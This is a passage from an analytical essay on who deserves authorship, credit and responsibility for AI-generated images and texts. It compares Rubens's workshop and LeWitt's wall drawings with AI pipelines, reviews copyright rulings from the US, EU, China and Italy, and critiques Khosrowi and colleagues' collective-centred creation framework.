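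The legal commentary *Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 8 juillet 2022* (2023) describes the court's reasons for the first ruling as exclusively procedural, so Perrotin's gallery went too far in calling the ruling a landmark for conceptual art. Neither court had to decide whether Druet was the author of the wax figures on their own, or whether he was a co-author of the installations. Guino had succeeded with a co-authorship claim, and Henderson finds it baffling that Druet did not make one. A lawyer quoted in ArtMajeur's *Why the Dropped Maurizio Cattelan Authorship Lawsuit Sets a New Legal Precedent* thought co-authorship would be the real question in any new suit against Cattelan himself.

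Procedure can also hinder co-authors. In a dispute over films that Claude Chabrol made with the screenwriter Paul Gégauff, the defendants objected that not all the co-authors or their heirs were taking part. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-182/24* (2025) allows France to require a claimant to bring every co-holder of the copyright into the case, unless that makes access to justice impossible or excessively difficult. A claimant can meet this requirement when the co-authors are one sculptor and one painter, but no claimant could meet it for an AI picture if every data creator counted as a co-author.

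### Art made from instructions

Cattelan at least saw the wax figures and altered some of them. Sol LeWitt, an American conceptual artist, often left even the final drawing to others. From the late 1960s he wrote instructions for wall drawings, sometimes with a diagram, and assistants or volunteers carried them out. An instruction might ask for lines of a certain length in certain colours and let the drafter decide where each line went. Two teams following the same instructions therefore produce different drawings, and museums show both as LeWitts. He accepted such differences in advance and even regarded the drafters' errors as part of the work. Museums often record who first drew a piece, so the drafters can get recognition without being its authors.

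LeWitt's wall drawings show that an artist can direct a work without approving each version of it. He could be the author of a drawing he had never seen because people regarded the plan as the work and the lines on a particular wall as one performance of it. Henderson finds a tension in copyright law, which protects expression but not ideas, yet tends to favour the person with the idea in questions of authorship. That tension is weaker in LeWitt's case because the words of his instruction already expressed his idea.

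### The workshop argument applied to AI

These cases suggest an argument about AI outputs, which runs as follows.

1. Whoever directs a work and approves the finished result gets the credit for it, even if others carried it out.
2. Whoever gets the credit for a work answers for what is wrong with it.
3. A particular party in the AI pipeline directs and approves the output.
4. Therefore that party gets the credit for the output and answers for it.

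The first premise fits Rubens well, and also Auguste Rodin, who, as Noce points out, left the carving of his marbles to other sculptors. Guino is the exception, because his freedom in carrying out the work earned him a half share. The second premise is weaker. De Piles shows that a master's name suffered for bad pictures, but a master could unknowingly approve a harm such as the merchant's face in the *Rebel Angels*. Nor does the premise excuse anyone else. An assistant who painted the insult would be to blame even if Rubens got all the praise for the picture.

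The third premise depends on who counts as the master. A prompter is a good candidate in the later stages. Someone who generates four pictures, discards three and keeps asking for changes to the fourth is doing much what Rubens did when a pupil brought him a canvas. The resemblance is weaker at the start, because Rubens drew the composition. A prompter who types a request for a drunken Hercules with satyrs has chosen a subject, as a patron does. Prompters can move closer to Rubens by supplying a sketch, specifying the layout or redoing parts of the picture, and some spend hours on this.

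People value LeWitt's instructions as the work itself, while most users treat a prompt as a means of getting a picture and throw it away afterwards. His example is therefore weak support for crediting someone who only types a sentence. The judges in the Cattelan case dismissed Druet's claim without deciding how much direction makes someone an author, so their judgment can hardly settle the rights in pictures from the image generator DALL·E, as the law firm Bird & Bird suggested it could. Many copyright systems also apply a separate test of whether a human made the creative choices.

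The prompter asked for the false photograph to show a bribe, saw the picture and published it, so the argument works here and the prompter is responsible for the lie. The argument works much less well for the copied composition. The prompter approved that too, but had no way to recognise whose it was, just as Rubens might have approved the merchant's face without being able to tell whose it was.

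A base developer is more like Rubens the teacher. The developer's training often gives the outputs a house style, as Rubens's teaching did for his workshop's pictures. But the developer doesn't design any particular output and normally never sees one. Rubens was sometimes absent too, but when he went to England on a diplomatic mission, the painter Willem Panneels managed the workshop for him and could look at the pictures.

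Most AI outputs reach the user without anyone at the developer or the deployer looking at them. If a service made ten million pictures a day and a reviewer spent ten seconds on each, checking them would take almost 28,000 hours a day. Software can do some of this checking, and a deployer who filters outputs comes closer than the developer to Rubens's final check of his workshop's pictures. But Rubens could reject a picture for any reason, while a filter catches the kinds of fault it was built for.

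This lack of inspection weakens a developer's or deployer's claim to credit for a fine picture, because neither chose it, but it is a poor excuse for a harmful one, at least where checking was feasible. A master who sent out pictures without looking at them would likewise deserve less praise for the good ones and more criticism for the bad ones. The second premise therefore needs changing, because a party can be answerable for a work without having earned credit for it.

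The developer of a base model may have more in common with Antwerp's panel makers than with Rubens. The panel makers were responsible for the soundness of the wood, whatever the painter put on it. A developer can likewise test a model before release and take responsibility for defects that appear in ordinary use. But the comparison understates the developer's part, because a model supplies most of what a short prompt leaves open, while a panel contributes nothing to the design of a picture.

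### Assistants who never joined

In 1611 Rubens told the engraver Jacob de Bie that he had turned away more than a hundred would-be pupils, including relatives of his own and of his wife. Those he accepted knew that their work would go out under his name, and they got training in return. Much of the case for letting a master take the credit rests on this bargain. Most data creators never agreed to anything similar. The developer gave them no instructions and often no payment. They are closer to painters whose pictures a workshop copied without asking. Unlike Rubens, a developer or prompter who claims all the credit for an output therefore can't rely on the consent of those whose work was used.

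Consent does not always settle who gets credit, even among people who did join. In France, as Artquest explains, an author cannot sign away the right to be named. An assistant who turns out to be an author keeps that right, whatever he agreed to at the start. Guino's son brought his suit 47 years after the collaboration ended.

Blame depends more on whether someone could have refused. A pupil ordered to paint the merchant as a devil could have refused, and he would share the blame if he went ahead. A photographer whose picture is already in a dataset has no such chance to refuse. Someone who licenses pictures to a developer for a stated purpose can refuse, but only for that purpose.

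The comparison also fits fine-tuners less well. Rubens knew his pupils well enough to doubt that any of them could paint the rebel angels, but the developer of a downloadable model often has no such knowledge of its fine-tuners. Their relationship is more like the one Rubens had with van Dyck once van Dyck was working for himself. Rubens had helped train him but was not responsible for the portraits van Dyck later painted in London. A fine-tuned model, unlike van Dyck, cannot be responsible for anything, so the fine-tuner has to take on the master's responsibility for whatever the fine-tuning changed.

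The developer is still responsible for what it taught the model and for how it released the model, just as a master who taught a pupil to forge signatures would be responsible for that teaching even if he no longer knew where the pupil worked.

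## Authorship in copyright law

A court in a copyright dispute often has to decide who the author of a work is. Copyright is the right to stop others from copying a work, and in most countries it belongs at first to the author, who can then sell it. It covers a work's expression (its particular words, lines or sounds) but not its ideas. The tests that courts apply to AI outputs come mostly from older disputes over photographs, statues and films.

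### How courts identify an author

In 1882 the photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde. A printing company made 85,000 copies, and Sarony sued. The company argued that a photograph mechanically reproduces whatever is in front of the lens and so has no author. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and upheld Sarony's award of $610. It held that Sarony was the author because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression. The court declined to decide whether an ordinary photograph, taken without such preparation, would also qualify.

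They found support in an English decision of the previous year, *Nottage v. Jackson*. A London firm had sent an employee to a country town to photograph the Australian cricket team, and then registered itself as the author. The English judges held that the author was the employee, because he was the "effective cause" of the picture. The firm had only arranged the job and owned the business that printed and sold the result. But under current American law, something an employee makes as part of their job is a "work made for hire", and the statute names the employer as its author.

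A century later, the justices had to decide whether that rule covered a sculptor working on commission. The Community for Creative Non-Violence (CCNV), a Washington group that campaigned for homeless people, wanted a modern Nativity scene for Christmas 1985. The trial court's opinion, *652 F. Supp. 1453* on vLex, lists what the group decided in advance: two adults and an infant, all black and life-sized, huddled on a steam grate, with simulated steam and the title "Third World America". The sculptor James Earl Reid made the figures and, according to the appeal court's opinion, *846 F.2d 1485*, changed their form and arrangement at the members' request. Neither side had mentioned copyright, and both later tried to register the copyright.

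In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the author is generally the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". Reid had worked for less than two months, in his own studio with his own tools, and was not CCNV's employee, so CCNV could not claim authorship as his employer. The Court left open whether CCNV was a joint author, and the parties settled before any court decided.

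CCNV's instructions were much like a detailed prompt followed by several rounds of corrections. They did not make the group the sole author, because Reid turned them into figures. If a prompter gives the same instructions to an image model, no human sculptor does Reid's work, so the result may have no author.

Many people contribute to a film, but American courts don't count most of them as its authors. Jefri Aalmuhammed advised the director Spike Lee on *Malcolm X* (1992). He revised parts of the script, coached actors on set, created at least two scenes, translated Arabic for the subtitles and helped with editing. He was credited as an Islamic technical consultant, and sued to be recognised as a co-author. In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), a federal appeals court accepted that his contributions were substantial and that copyright could have protected some of them separately. He still lost,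 because Lee and the studio, Warner Bros., controlled the film, could ignore his suggestions and had never shown that they intended to share authorship with him. The judges worried that an author who risked losing sole ownership would stop asking for advice.

In the European Union, copyright requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, which the Court of Justice identifies by looking for free and creative choices. *Painer* (2011) concerned nursery-school portraits of Natascha Kampusch, which newspapers printed without the photographer's permission after Kampusch escaped her kidnapper in 2006. The newspapers argued that such pictures leave little room for creativity. The Court answered that a portrait photographer chooses the background, pose, lighting, framing and angle, and can give the picture a "personal touch" through those choices. A year later, in *Football Dataco*,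 it held that the labour and skill of compiling football fixture lists did not justify copyright protection unless the compilers had also made creative choices.

### The American view of prompts

In the best-known American AI copyright case, the courts ruled that a machine cannot be an author but did not decide whether a person who prompts one can be. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025. The judges noted that under the Copyright Act a copyright's length depends on the author's life, an author's spouse can inherit rights, and a transfer needs a signature, none of which suits a machine. The Supreme Court declined to review *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on 2 March 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*.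 Mills's conclusion that the line is now set holds only for the exclusion of machines as authors. The appeals court did not consider how much a person must do to be an author, because Thaler argued too late that he was the author himself.

In 2023, the US Copyright Office limited the registration of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic by Kris Kashtanova, to the text and the selection and arrangement of the pages. It excluded the individual pictures, which the image generator Midjourney had produced. Kashtanova had worked through hundreds of intermediate images, but the Office compared a Midjourney user to a client who gives an artist general directions. It also considered the retouching of a character's lips too slight to qualify that picture for copyright.

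The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a user sufficient control over the output. The Office reasons that a prompt mainly conveys ideas, and that even when it describes expression in detail, the user does not control how the system turns the description into a picture. Repeating the process only gives the user more results to choose from, which the Office compared to rolling dice again.

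To illustrate the second step, the Office asked an image generator for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system supplied the cat's breed, colouring, pose and facial expression, none of which the prompt specified, and added a human hand holding the newspaper.

Some commenters on the Office's inquiry pointed out that human artists also rely on chance, and cited Jackson Pollock's dripped paint. The Office answered that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the place of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. On this view, authorship depends on control, which an artist can have without being able to predict every drop.

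The comparison with photography is harder to answer. American courts now protect most snapshots, although many photographers put less thought into pressing the button than a patient prompter puts into a picture. But a photographer who points the camera at a particular street determines nearly everything in the frame, whereas a prompter leaves many details to the random seed. Even a prompter who sets the seed has not chosen what it will produce. This distinction is reasonable, though it weakens as systems let users adjust one detail at a time.

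The U.S. Copyright Office already registers some works that combine human and AI contributions. In January 2025, it registered the picture *A Single Piece of American Cheese* because the applicant had arranged the image by selecting and regenerating about 35 separate regions. It also recognizes copyright in human drawings that remain visible in a generator's output. In both cases, copyright covers only the human contribution.

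*Allen v. Perlmutter* may produce the first American judgment on whether writing prompts can make someone the author of an AI-generated image. Jason Allen won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with at least 624 Midjourney prompts and then edited with other software. The Copyright Office was willing to register his edits if he gave up any claim to the Midjourney image, but he refused. He sued in 2024, both sides asked the judge to decide without a trial, and Allen filed a reply on 16 January 2026. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* lists no decision after that.

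If each of his prompts produced four candidates, Allen chose from about 2,500 pictures. Picking one of 2,500 conveys as much information as answering eleven or twelve yes-or-no questions (log₂ 2,496 ≈ 11.3), which is very little compared with what is visible in the picture. The amount of information in a choice does not measure its creativity, and Allen's prompts also conveyed information. Still, the comparison suggests that his case should rest more on what he asked for and changed than on how many results he looked through.

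### Chinese and Italian courts

Chinese judges have been more willing to treat a prompter as an author. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled in favour of Li, who had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman. A blogger had removed the picture's watermark and used it to illustrate a poem. Li had written a long list of things to include and exclude, set the technical parameters and revised both after seeing early results. The judges found that these choices reflected his aesthetic judgement, recognised him as the author and awarded him 500 yuan, about $70. In a case reported in 2025, a court in Changshu protected a picture of a heart-shaped balloon on water that its maker had refined in Midjourney and then in photo-editing software.

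Other Chinese claimants have lost because of weak evidence. A designer lost a suit in Zhangjiagang over pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. The prompts were short, the designer had no original record of the process, and an attempt to reproduce the pictures failed. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim over a picture of a cat pendant because the claimant offered only a later simulation of how it was made. The judges expected evidence from the time of creation that showed the claimant's thinking, instructions and revisions.

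These decisions are compatible with Li's victory, since he had shown the court how changing his settings changed the picture. But they make prompters' claims depend on deployers. Someone who uses an online service may be unable to repeat a result simply because the deployer has replaced the model, which has no bearing on how creative the original session was.

In September 2025, Italy changed its statute to refer to "human" works of the intellect and to expressly cover works that people make with AI (Apa and Marchisotti, 2025, *Italy enacts comprehensive AI law that establishes human authorship requirement*). Riva, Ottolini and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, expect authorship to depend on the human choices in conceiving, selecting, prompting, arranging or refining an output.

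An early case concerned Italian Brainrot, a cast of AI-generated internet characters with mock-Italian names. One of the most popular, Tung Tung Tung Sahur, is a wooden figure with a baseball bat. A French rights company and two creators, from Indonesia and Brazil, asked the Court of Genoa to halt sales of trading cards, figures and sticker albums. The judge refused on 6 November 2026. *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright*, in the newsletter The Tokyo Ticker (2026), summarises the order from Italian and trade reports. The main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session of about 15 minutes, with six prompts and a seventh whose result the creator discarded. The judge thought the session might have some value as circumstantial evidence but that it did not indicate a work of authorship. An unsigned list of characters did not help the claimants, who had to pay about €8,059 towards the other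 side's legal fees.

The order is provisional, and the claimants kept an unfair-competition claim for a full trial. In *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l'AI*, the lawyer Giulio Coraggio (2026) concludes from the case that creators must be able to prove their authorship. That seems right, since the judge found the evidence insufficient and did not rule that prompts can never make someone an author.

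The same court had earlier sided with a software user. The architect Chiara Biancheri used a fractal program to make a digital flower, which the broadcaster RAI used at the 2016 Sanremo song festival. The program could make random changes, but it also let users manipulate the underlying triangles and adjust the colours directly, as Wolters Kluwer's *Artificial intelligence, machine learning and creativity in visual art* explains. The Genoa court recognised her as the author, and Italy's Court of Cassation let that result stand in 2023. Il Sole 24 Ore's *You can protect prompt if you prove human creative input* reads the 2023 judgment as a rule that artists get protection if they prove their creative process. The passage in English translation from the IP Case Law Conference is more cautious, stating that it would have been necessary to examine how far the tool had absorbed the artist's creative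 work, which RAI had not asked the lower courts to do.

In a California case, a game company wants a ruling that nobody owns characters like Tung Tung Tung Sahur, which was created in fifteen minutes. NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) quotes a lawyer for the creators' side as saying that even a 30-second drawing can have copyright. He is right that copyright requires little creativity and no minimum effort. But a person who makes a quick drawing draws every line, and it is unclear whether the details of an AI picture come from its user. The creator's best contribution may have been the concept, a walking version of the drum that wakes Indonesian Muslims for a meal before the Ramadan fast, and copyright does not protect concepts. The case may not settle the question of authorship, because the creators' company has countersued over trademarks and has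 not sought an American copyright registration.

A Canadian court may have to decide a similar dispute. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Canadian music publishers intervened in a challenge to the registration of an AI-generated work, arguing that only humans can be authors.

### The rest of the pipeline

The prompter has the best claim to authorship of most outputs, but even that claim often fails. Other parties can author parts of the pipeline without authoring its outputs.

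Data creators are the authors of their own pictures and texts. They are rarely joint authors of an output, because American law requires joint authors to intend that their contributions form a single work. Most data creators never intended this, and they have even less control over the output than Aalmuhammed had over the film. Copyright also doesn't cover a general style that a model has learned from their work. But if an output visibly reproduces a particular work, the data creator remains the author of the reproduced part.

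A dataset maker can be the author of a dataset. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an alphabetical telephone directory was too routine for copyright, but that a creative selection or arrangement of facts could qualify. Such a copyright covers the selection as a whole, and a picture from a model trained on billions of images does not reproduce that selection or show the dataset maker's creative choices, if there were any.

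The base developer, as employer, is usually the author of the training code, but not of outputs whose expression it did not choose. The Beijing judges recognised Li as the author and ruled out the designers of Stable Diffusion, who had not intended to make that picture and had only produced a tool. The London firm in *Nottage* lost for a similar reason, even though it had ordered a photograph of those particular cricketers.

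A developer's claim can succeed when the developer has created the output in advance, as video game makers do. In *Midway v. Artic* (1983), an American appeals court compared playing an arcade game to changing channels on a television. The players affected the order of the images, but the game's makers had already created all of them. A base developer has not created its model's outputs in advance, and could be surprised by most of them.

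A fine-tuner's claim to authorship depends on how much of the fine-tuner's own expression appears in the output. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a politician's face determines what the outputs will show, but the face is not the fine-tuner's expression. An illustrator who fine-tunes a model on her own drawings has a better claim if recognisable parts of them appear in the output. Deployers usually contribute rules, such as a ban on nudity or an instruction to be brief, which don't determine how the output expresses its content. A deployer that places each output inside a card it designed could be the author of the card design.

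Many deployers promise in their terms of service that users will own the outputs. Such a promise can stop the deployer from claiming copyright, but it cannot create a copyright if the output has no human author. Vessia (2026) describes rapid growth in private, contractual rules for digital services, which helps explain why users may believe they own something that no court would protect.

### Authorship and responsibility

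Someone can be responsible for an output that has no author. If a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, that answer probably has no author under the American approach, because the patient typed only a question and nobody at the company wrote the answer. The lack of a copyright owner would hardly be a defense for the company. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that a Munich court held OpenAI liable for song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and refused to shift that liability to users who had typed simple prompts.

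If responsibility required authorship, people could escape blame by doing less. A prompter who spent days refining a libellous picture might be its author and therefore responsible for it, while one who got an equally damaging picture from a single sentence would not. Most people would consider the second prompter no less at fault for publishing it.

Authorship also does not make someone responsible for every harm that a work causes. CCNV supplied the base of "Third World America", including the steam equipment. If the steam had scalded a passer-by because CCNV had ignored a faulty valve, CCNV would have been at fault whether or not it was an author, and Reid would not have been at fault merely because he made the figures. A base developer that knows its model gives dangerous medical advice and releases it unchanged can still be careless, even though it is too remote from the model's answers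 to be their author. The work-made-for-hire rule separates authorship from personal fault even further, because it can make a company the author of a text that none of its managers has read.

Authorship is still useful evidence of responsibility when the expression itself causes the harm. A novelist who attributes an invented crime to a real neighbour chose the defamatory words. For the same reason, a prompter's records can be evidence of both authorship and responsibility. Allen's 624 prompts support his claim that he shaped the picture, and if it had defamed someone, they would also help to show that he knew what it contained. A short session is much weaker evidence of innocence than a long one is of knowledge, since a person can recognise a lie in a picture after typing only one prompt.

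In the United States, a person who prompted the false photograph with a single request for a bribe scene probably would not count as its author. The photographer is the author of the composition that the image copies. An Italian prosecutor would not need to settle either question of authorship, because the law that added "human" to the copyright statute also made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI). The offence requires publishing a deceptive image without the consent of the person it shows and causing that person unjust harm, as the prompter did.

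## Credit as a matter of degree

In copyright law, a contributor either is an author or isn't, and most contributors to an AI output are not. Credit can be a matter of degree. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark's *Diffusing the Creator* (2023) proposes a framework, collective-centred creation, in which people and even machines can be creators to a greater or lesser degree. Their *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs* (2024) extends the framework from pictures to text and code.

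The framework grew out of Clark and Khosrowi's earlier argument that when scientists use a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, there is often no single discoverer. Similarly, most AI outputs have no single creator. A collective makes them, and each member deserves credit according to the nature and significance of its contribution. They use "creator" to mean any person or thing that contributes significantly to producing an output, which is a looser standard than being its artist or author.

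### What counts in a contribution

Relevance and non-redundancy both depend on what the output would have been without the contribution. A contribution is relevant if it made a difference, and non-redundant if nothing else would have taken its place. A helper who hands a painter her brushes scores low on both, because the painter could fetch them herself. A friend who suggests the composition scores higher. As with the but-for test, the result depends on how one describes the output.

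Control is the ability to steer an output precisely and reliably, or to keep it as it is. It doesn't require an intention, and a contributor can have it without using it. A prompter who happens to get the picture she wants on the first try still has control if she would have corrected a worse one.

Originality concerns the contribution, not the finished output. If someone asks a system for an image of a cheese wheel shaped like Donald Trump rolling down a hill, the idea is the prompter's, but the system has to supply its appearance. Khosrowi and colleagues would count that as an original contribution if the system had learned new connections that let it produce a coherent image rather than just a collage.

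Time and effort are measured as a share of the total work, and for a machine they mean computation. Someone who hands brushes to a painter for hundreds of hours may earn a little credit for that time, but inefficient effort counts for less.

Leadership means steering the work with a particular aim in mind, which AI systems cannot do because they have no intentions. Independence means working without detailed guidance. AI systems can have a limited form of independence, since developers do not set the weights by hand and so do not fully decide what a system learns.

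The last feature is directness. The less direct a contribution is, the less its other features add to the contributor's credit. A friend who lends a painter a rent-free studio may be indispensable to her, but does not shape any particular painting, so being indispensable earns the friend less credit for the paintings.

No single feature is necessary or sufficient, and there is no threshold above which a contributor becomes a creator.

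### Jill and Jake

Jake types "cat on a mat" into Stable Diffusion, gets four pictures and takes the first. He has no composition, colours or style in mind and could not have made the picture himself. Jill, an experienced artist, wants an image for an environmental agency that shows a polluted ocean in the palm of a hand. She starts from her own sketch, refines her prompts through many versions, regenerates parts of the picture, and uses an add-on called ControlNet to pose the hand. She stops when the picture matches her plan, and she could have made something similar in Photoshop.

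Khosrowi and colleagues score the prompter and the system high or low on each feature, except that leadership does not apply to the system. The table groups the features by who scores high on them.

| Who scores high | Jill's ocean picture | Jake's cat |
|---|---|---|
| Both prompter and system | Relevance, time and effort, originality, directness | Directness |
| Prompter only | Non-redundancy, control, leadership, independence | Independence |
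| System only | None | Relevance, non-redundancy, control, time and effort |
| Neither | None | Originality, leadership |

They conclude that Jill deserves a large share of the credit and that she used the system as little more than a tool, while Stable Diffusion has a stronger claim to credit for the cat picture than Jake does.

The scores for non-redundancy are hard to defend. The system scores low with Jill, who could have managed without it, and high with Jake, who could not. But suppose Jill had typed Jake's prompt and taken the first cat. The system would have done exactly what it did for Jake. It would still have counted as redundant because Jill can draw cats, but a skill she never used should not reduce the system's contribution.

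### Users, systems, developers and data creators

Most prompters fall somewhere between Jake and Jill. Casual prompters easily overrate their contribution because they never see what another random seed or a slightly different wording would have produced. Khosrowi and colleagues call this an illusion of creatorship. If Jake would have been happy with any cat, he was more like a gallery visitor choosing a picture than its creator.

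AI systems can be co-creators of text too. Khosrowi and colleagues imagine a novelist who asks ChatGPT for a plot and follows it precisely. They think ChatGPT has some claim to be a co-creator because its plan determines the general course of the book, although the novelist controls the details and writes the prose. They wonder whether people would see ChatGPT as a mere tool if the novelist wrote the plan and ChatGPT wrote the prose. If so, people would be crediting a person for writing prose but not a machine for the same work, which would suggest that their judgements depend partly on who contributed.

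Developers usually don't qualify as co-creators. Their skill and effort count for much less under the framework because they make pictures possible without making any particular one. Tuning a model to produce attractive pictures gives them some imprecise control over the results. Blocking certain kinds of picture gives them negative control, since it rules out some outputs without determining what the rest look like.

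Data creators are the most complicated group. Collectively, they are highly relevant, because there would be no model without them. But they contribute in this way to every output, so this does not explain why a particular picture looks as it does. Khosrowi and colleagues contrast this with the case of Jamal, an invented digital artist with a distinctive style. If a prompter asks for a picture in that style, removing Jamal's work from the training data would change the result greatly. If his colours had been warmer, the picture's would be too. His contribution is indirect, but they consider him a distant co-creator who can reasonably ask for credit, demand that people seek his consent, or refuse the role. By contrast, Jimmy, who posted 27 ordinary photographs of his cat, makes no recognisable difference to the cat pictures the model generates.

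One data creator can therefore have a stronger claim to a particular picture than the whole group has, even though removing the whole group would do more damage to the model. The framework is less helpful when a few hundred artists share a style. In an example from Khosrowi and colleagues, a striking picture of a spaceship landing on a desert planet would look like a teenager's pencil drawing without decades of work by concept artists. Removing any one of those artists might change almost nothing. They deserve credit as a group, but the framework does not show how to pass it on to individuals.

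It is also unclear when a data creator's contribution counts as direct. A computer science professor at Texas A&M complained that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had reproduced large chunks of his code. Khosrowi and colleagues score his contribution high on everything except leadership and independence, which implies that it was direct. But they call Jamal's contribution indirect because his style reached the output through a trained model, and so did the professor's code. The most likely explanation for the difference is that much more of the professor's own expression survived. If so, directness depends partly on how closely the output resembles the creator's work, and a photographer whose picture was closely copied would get more credit than someone whose style was borrowed.

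### Rival accounts

Hertzmann (2018) argues in *Can Computers Create Art?* that AI programs are only tools. He says that their results can be surprising, but so can the way watercolour flows on paper, and that there is always a human behind the artwork. He expected all foreseeable computer art to take its makers considerable time and effort. That describes Jill's work but not Jake's one-line prompt, which was not possible with the programs Hertzmann discussed.

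Hertzmann's better argument is that art is a social act, which only beings with something like the status of a person can perform. The Grand Canyon is beautiful, but nobody considers it art. He also criticises theories that list the attributes of an artist, such as originality or growth, asking "How much is enough?" People don't need these attributes to make art, since an unoriginal painter is still a painter. Collective-centred creation faces the same question because it lists features without setting a threshold. But it is only meant to measure contributions to making something, so it can be used to give a machine some credit without calling it an artist. Hertzmann has not changed his mind. Bauman, in *Aaron Hertzmann on Caring about People*, reports his view that AI can automate certain tasks but that authorship is a human social construct based on relationships and agency.

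Calling the system a tool doesn't settle which person gets the credit. Hertzmann says that people currently credit automatic software's output to its author, and he worries that calling a program an artist would deprive its designers of that credit. Applied to Jake's cat, the current practice might favour the developer over Jake.

In *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art*, written after the sale of *Edmond de Belamy*, McCormack, Gifford and Hutchings (2019) hold that authors can include the software's creator, the person who trained it and adjusted its parameters to produce the work, and artists whose work features prominently in the training data. They add that an open-source licence may remove a legal duty to name contributors but does not remove the moral one.

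This account fits *Belamy* well, because Obvious chose the picture and says it also trained the network. In a present-day pipeline, a company trains the model and someone else asks for the picture. Jill trained nothing, so she is an author on this account only if refining prompts and settings counts as adjusting parameters. Collective-centred creation fits her case better.

Anscomb, in *Creating Art with AI*, takes a middle position. She discusses AICAN, a system that Ahmed Elgammal and his colleagues trained on 80,000 images from five centuries of Western art. Like an ordinary GAN, it learned to produce images that its discriminator classified as art. But it was also penalized whenever the discriminator could assign an image to a known style, which pushed it towards unfamiliar styles. In a test, people thought AICAN's pictures were by human artists 75% of the time, compared with 85% for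 a set of abstract expressionist paintings. Elgammal exhibited the pictures with AICAN as their sole creator.

Anscomb disagrees with him. A creative agent must know how to produce something valuable and be able to judge the result, and AICAN only applied a standard that Elgammal's team had chosen. But its results were not accidental, so she thinks it may deserve some production credit for the features it generated. How much depends on what makes art valuable. The system supplied much of the value if only aesthetic qualities matter, but a smaller share if art can also be valuable in other ways.

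Anscomb disagrees with Khosrowi and colleagues less than their terms suggest. What she calls production credit is close to what they call creatorship. But she points out that a contributor's share depends on which of the output's qualities people value, and their scores leave this out.

In *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, Cross questions the assumption behind most of these accounts that the picture is what deserves credit. Some artists use image generators to explore what a model has learned. For *Critically Extant*, Sofia Crespo asked for pictures of endangered species and got images that looked little like them, because the internet has so few pictures of these animals. The image of the Taurus gudgeon, a small Turkish fish, did not look like a fish at all. Tighter control over the results would have defeated the purpose, so low control is a poor reason to give Crespo less credit. Khosrowi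 and colleagues could point to her leadership, but they would still be dividing credit for the image, when her achievement was mainly the investigation.

### Credit for a machine

Khosrowi and colleagues use another version of Jake's story to defend giving credit to systems. Jake asks an artistic friend, Jana, for a picture of a cat on a mat. She looks at some cat pictures and casually sketches a few versions. She would get credit, so they think it begs the question to deny credit to Stable Diffusion for a similar contribution. They also argue that if Jake does not deserve the credit for the picture, it must go to someone or something else.

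Moruzzi, in *Big Tech is wrong*, written after the March 2025 appeal ruling against Stephen Thaler, gives a reason to treat them differently. Someone who knocks over pots of paint directly causes the splashes on the floor, but nobody would call that person their author, even if the result resembles a Jackson Pollock. Moruzzi wants to keep authorship human while crediting the many people whose work goes into a creation. Spilled paint is an imperfect comparison for Stable Diffusion, which reliably produces cats when people ask for them. But the example shows that directness, which Khosrowi and colleagues define in purely causal terms, cannot establish authorship by itself.

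Khosrowi and colleagues' claim that credit has to go somewhere is also doubtful. If a random seed gives the cat a handsome orange coat, nobody needs to get credit for the coat, just as nobody gets credit for the Grand Canyon. They accept something similar elsewhere, when they say that it does little harm if a little of the credit for a Mexican restaurant's routine website text goes unclaimed.

Credit can record how something was made or reward those who made it. A system belongs in the record, because viewers may want to know that a system drew a picture, but it has no use for a reward. According to McCormack and colleagues, the US Copyright Office made a similar distinction in 1984, when it listed the program Racter as an author of a book but not as the copyright claimant. Naming a system on a label becomes a problem when its name replaces those of the people who contributed.

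### Adding up the scores

The framework has no rule for combining the features. One could write a contributor's credit *C* as

$$C = d\,(w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n)$$

where each *f* is a score, each *w* is the weight of that feature, and *d* is directness on a scale from 0 to 1. Khosrowi and colleagues supply neither a formula nor weights. This simple formula would even contradict them, because a contributor with no directness would get no credit, and they hold that no single feature is necessary.

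The choice of weights can decide a close case. Counting the "high" scores in the table puts Jill ahead of the system by eight to four, and the system ahead of Jake by five to two. But relevance, non-redundancy and control all concern what would have happened otherwise, so the system gets three points for much the same thing. Counting them as one feature reduces its lead over Jake to three to two, and if computing also doesn't count as effort, the two tie. Jill stays well ahead under both changes, so the verdict on her is much more secure than the one on Jake.

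Khosrowi and colleagues want to make disagreements about such cases visible, and do not claim to settle them. The scores help because someone who ranks Jake above the system can say which score or weight they think is wrong. In *Generative AI and the Attribution of Credit in Artistic Creation*, a talk at Luxembourg Art Week, Khosrowi and Finn (2025) still held that creatorship comes in degrees and depends on the nature and significance of each contribution, which leaves the weights as open as before.

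The framework also treats control as zero-sum, so that the less control a prompter has, the more the system has. This does not fit the definition of control. Khosrowi and colleagues say that Stable Diffusion would control Jake's picture if it produced the same one even when he tried to change it. But if Jake had asked for a dog, he would have got a dog, and another seed would have given him a different cat. Much of the cat's appearance was due to chance, which neither Jake nor Stable Diffusion controlled.

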